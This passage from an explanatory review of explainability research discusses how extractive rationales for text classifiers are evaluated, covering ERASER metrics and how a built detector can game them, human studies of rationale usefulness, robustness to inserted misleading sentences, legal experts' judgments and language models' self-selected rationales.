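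For "not bad beer" with the rationale "not bad", the sufficiency score would fall from 0.05 to 0.85 − 1 = −0.15, and the comprehensiveness score would rise from 0.25 to 0.85 − 0 = 0.85. No better scores are possible, because comprehensiveness minus sufficiency equals m(r) − m(x without r), which can't exceed 1. The detector reaches that limit whenever it identifies the input correctly.

The table gives results on film reviews, with every rationale containing 10% of the words. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of the sufficiency score, but the table uses ERASER's sign, so a lower score is better.

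| Words selected by | Comprehensiveness, before | After | Sufficiency, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

With the detector, random words score higher on comprehensiveness than LIME's words do without it. (The paper gives identical figures for random words on BoolQ, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.) Sufficiency changes less because the original classifier was already confident, at 86% on average, when given only the rationale.

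Such a detector would have to be built deliberately, but training can have a milder effect of the same kind, for instance when a model's loss directly rewards high scores on these two tests, as in Brinner and Zarrieß's single-transformer model. The scores are therefore more reliable for comparing methods on one fixed model than for comparing different models.

Hsia and colleagues also achieved a high score on EVAL-X, a metric designed to detect encoding. They took the classifier's predicted label and selected the ten words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X's predictor classified 83.7% of the reviews correctly from these words, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on whole reviews, which is close enough to pass their test for encoding. These words probably are real evidence about the sentiment, so the high score is reasonable. But the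 selection used only the classifier's predicted label, so a high EVAL-X score can't show which words the classifier relied on.

### How many words people need

Short rationales are supposed to be easier for people to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* with LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model that can produce rationales of any chosen length. They took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and showed Mechanical Turk workers 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the words, replacing the rest with ellipses of random length. The 110 workers guessed whether each review was positive or negative and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. No worker saw the same review twice. For comparison, some workers saw randomly chosen words of the same total length.

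At 10%, workers were right 61% of the time with the model's rationales and 63% with random words. They weren't more confident with the rationales either. The table shows the F1 score for recognizing negative reviews.

| Share of words shown | Rationale | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The advantage over random words appears when rationales contain 20% of a review's words and grows until they contain 40%. Shen and colleagues think additional words help little beyond that point. Earlier models for the same reviews usually selected 10–30% of the words.

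The two-point difference at 10% could easily be chance, since each condition had only about 585 judgments, so it doesn't show that rationales are worse than random words. The published significance test (p = 0.02) compares which labels the workers chose, not how often they were right. Still, a tenth of a review can be enough for a trained predictor even when a person can learn almost nothing from it.

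The study is also only a limited test of whether workers understood the model. The model classified all 100 reviews correctly, so workers could do well just by recognizing the reviewer's opinion.

### Predicting and changing a model's answers

A stricter test is whether explanations help people predict what a model will do with new texts. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) recruited 173 people to work with classifiers that distinguish real hotel reviews from fake ones. People classify about 60% of such reviews correctly, while the BERT classifier got 89.8% right, so participants couldn't rely on their own judgment to predict its answers.

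Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For each one, they guessed the classifier's answer, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay. During training, most groups saw important words highlighted after each guess, and the highlights updated as they edited. The test reviews had no highlights. Each group had about 25 people.

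| Help during training | Answers guessed correctly | Test answers reversed by editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated-gradients highlights | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a linear copy of BERT | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| The same highlights and a word list | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the answers. The study could have missed a small benefit, since the 95% confidence interval for LIME's effect runs from −5.5 to +5.4 points.

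Editing gave clearer results. The linear copy is a simple classifier trained to imitate BERT, and the word list contains the 20 words it most strongly associates with each class. Participants who had the list reversed two and a half times as many answers as those without any help. Integrated gradients helped only while the highlights were visible, when people reversed 23.6% of the answers instead of 15.0%. About half of their first edits were to the top fifth of highlighted words, so they did use the highlights, but they learned little from them that applied to other reviews. That is a problem for rationales too, because each one explains a single prediction, while the word list describes the classifier's general behavior.

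Earlier studies had similar results. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses on five explanation methods. It tested whether people could predict a model's answers to new inputs and how those answers would change after an edit. With text, no method definitively improved people's ability to do both. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 crowdworkers each got 40 film reviews with explanations and then guessed a model's answers for 20 more. The explanations did not definitively improve their guesses.

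*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier study in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the words were random.

### Adding misleading text

A predictor that receives only selected words should be more robust to misleading text, provided the selector leaves that text out. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by inserting a sentence into each test text without changing the correct answer. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a positive beer review. They compared an ordinary BERT model with two select-then-predict models, SPECTRA and the bottleneck model of Paranjape and colleagues. The table shows scores before and after the insertion, using F1 for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and accuracy for the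 other datasets. The scores after insertion average the results from adding the sentence at the start and at the end of the text.

| Data | BERT, whole text | Bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
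| Hotels, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that the select-then-predict models' scores fell less on four of the five datasets, but these models often started with lower scores. Selecting words greatly improved the final score on beer reviews, and the bottleneck model also finished ahead of the ordinary model on FEVER. Final scores were nearly equal on MultiRC, and the ordinary model remained ahead on SQuAD.

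On hotel reviews, selection made things worse because the selectors had learned to pick words about cleanliness wherever they appeared. When the added sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the bottleneck model's selector picked the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with half the time when the adjective was "old" or "new". The position of the added sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, the bottleneck model's F1 fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence was at the end and to 40.9 when it was at the beginning.

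Training the selector on human rationales didn't help either. On MultiRC, it raised the F1 against human annotations from 15.8 to 36.1, but the selector then picked the misleading sentence 58.7% of the time instead of 35.8%. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 68.7% on the original texts, but after the insertion it was about the same with or without human rationales. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), crowdworkers rated a classifier's explanations as better when it had trained on human rationales. Such training can make explanations more convincing without making the model harder to mislead.

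Chen and colleagues trained the selector to ignore irrelevant text by inserting random Wikipedia sentences and penalizing it for picking them. This raised the bottleneck model's accuracy on FEVER texts with misleading sentences from 82.6% to 87.0%, almost the same as its accuracy on the original texts.

*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) showed that adding certain words to the input can change a model's rationale without changing its prediction. Training the models to keep their predictions stable did little to stabilize their rationales.

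### A lawyer's view of court rationales

In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) used both kinds of test on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict whether the court found a violation, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. They then extracted rationales with Brinner and Zarrieß's mask optimization and with ISR, which picks the best of several scoring methods for each text.

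Mask optimization scored 0.61 on sufficiency and 0.78 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random words. Higher is better for both scores here. A sufficiency of 0 means that the rationale is no better than a blank text, and 1 means that it is as good as the whole text.

A legal expert then received only the selected words from ten cases in which the court had found a violation, and judged whether they supported that outcome and were enough to establish it. The rationales from mask optimization failed both tests in seven cases, and those from ISR in nine. Many were fragments such as "on appeal . 15 . on 13". Mask optimization failed this often despite selecting 5,183 tokens in total, more than the 3,959 that a second expert needed when choosing rationales by hand.

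One expert judged ten cases, so the exact counts mean little. The expert assessed the rationales' plausibility, so the classifier may still respond to such fragments. But a lawyer couldn't use them to check or challenge its prediction.

The methods also selected different amounts of text, which affects their scores. When Namazov and colleagues removed equal shares of the words and retrained the classifier, plain attention did best, and ISR beat mask optimization. They also tried replacing the expert with language models. The best agreement on sufficiency was a kappa of 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71, which is too wide to show that language models can replace the expert.

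### Words that language models choose themselves

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked language models to classify a text and then select the words that supported the answer. The updated version covers four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral), all far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

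How well the rationales agreed with people's depended on the task. For single English sentences from film reviews, kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. For news articles about forced labor, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and the type of abuse. For evidence about climate claims, it was between 0.12 and 0.24, but the human annotators agreed with each other at only 0.36.

Brandl and Eberle then masked equal shares of the tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. The words the models chose had at least as much effect as those people chose, especially for the first 5–10% of tokens masked. They also had more effect than words ranked by two gradient-based methods, which often gave high scores to formatting, such as the marker at the beginning of the text.

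The comparison with people is fairer than the one with the gradient-based methods. Neither people nor models had ranked their words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered both sets by testing which words lowered the probability most, whereas the gradient-based methods used their own rankings. When the models' words were in random order, the early drop was much smaller. The experiment therefore shows that the models' selections include influential words, but not that the models can identify which words matter most.

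*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to teach language models to explain their own predictions faithfully. It uses an attribution method to find the most influential word in each text, then trains the model to give explanations based on that word, so the explanations can be only as faithful as the attribution method.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests based on removing words are unsuitable for a language model's explanations of its own decisions, partly because asking for an explanation can change the decision. That is a good reason to ask for the decision and the explanation separately, as Brandl and Eberle did for film reviews and news articles, but removal tests are still informative. If masking the chosen words never affects the answer, there is reason to doubt that the model relied on them.

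Other tests avoid incomplete texts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* found a correlation of 0.87 between model size and how often a model's edit changed its own answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting a model's answers. This benefit was clearer than in the studies with people, but the explanations were free text, so the result may not apply to people who receive only a few selected words.
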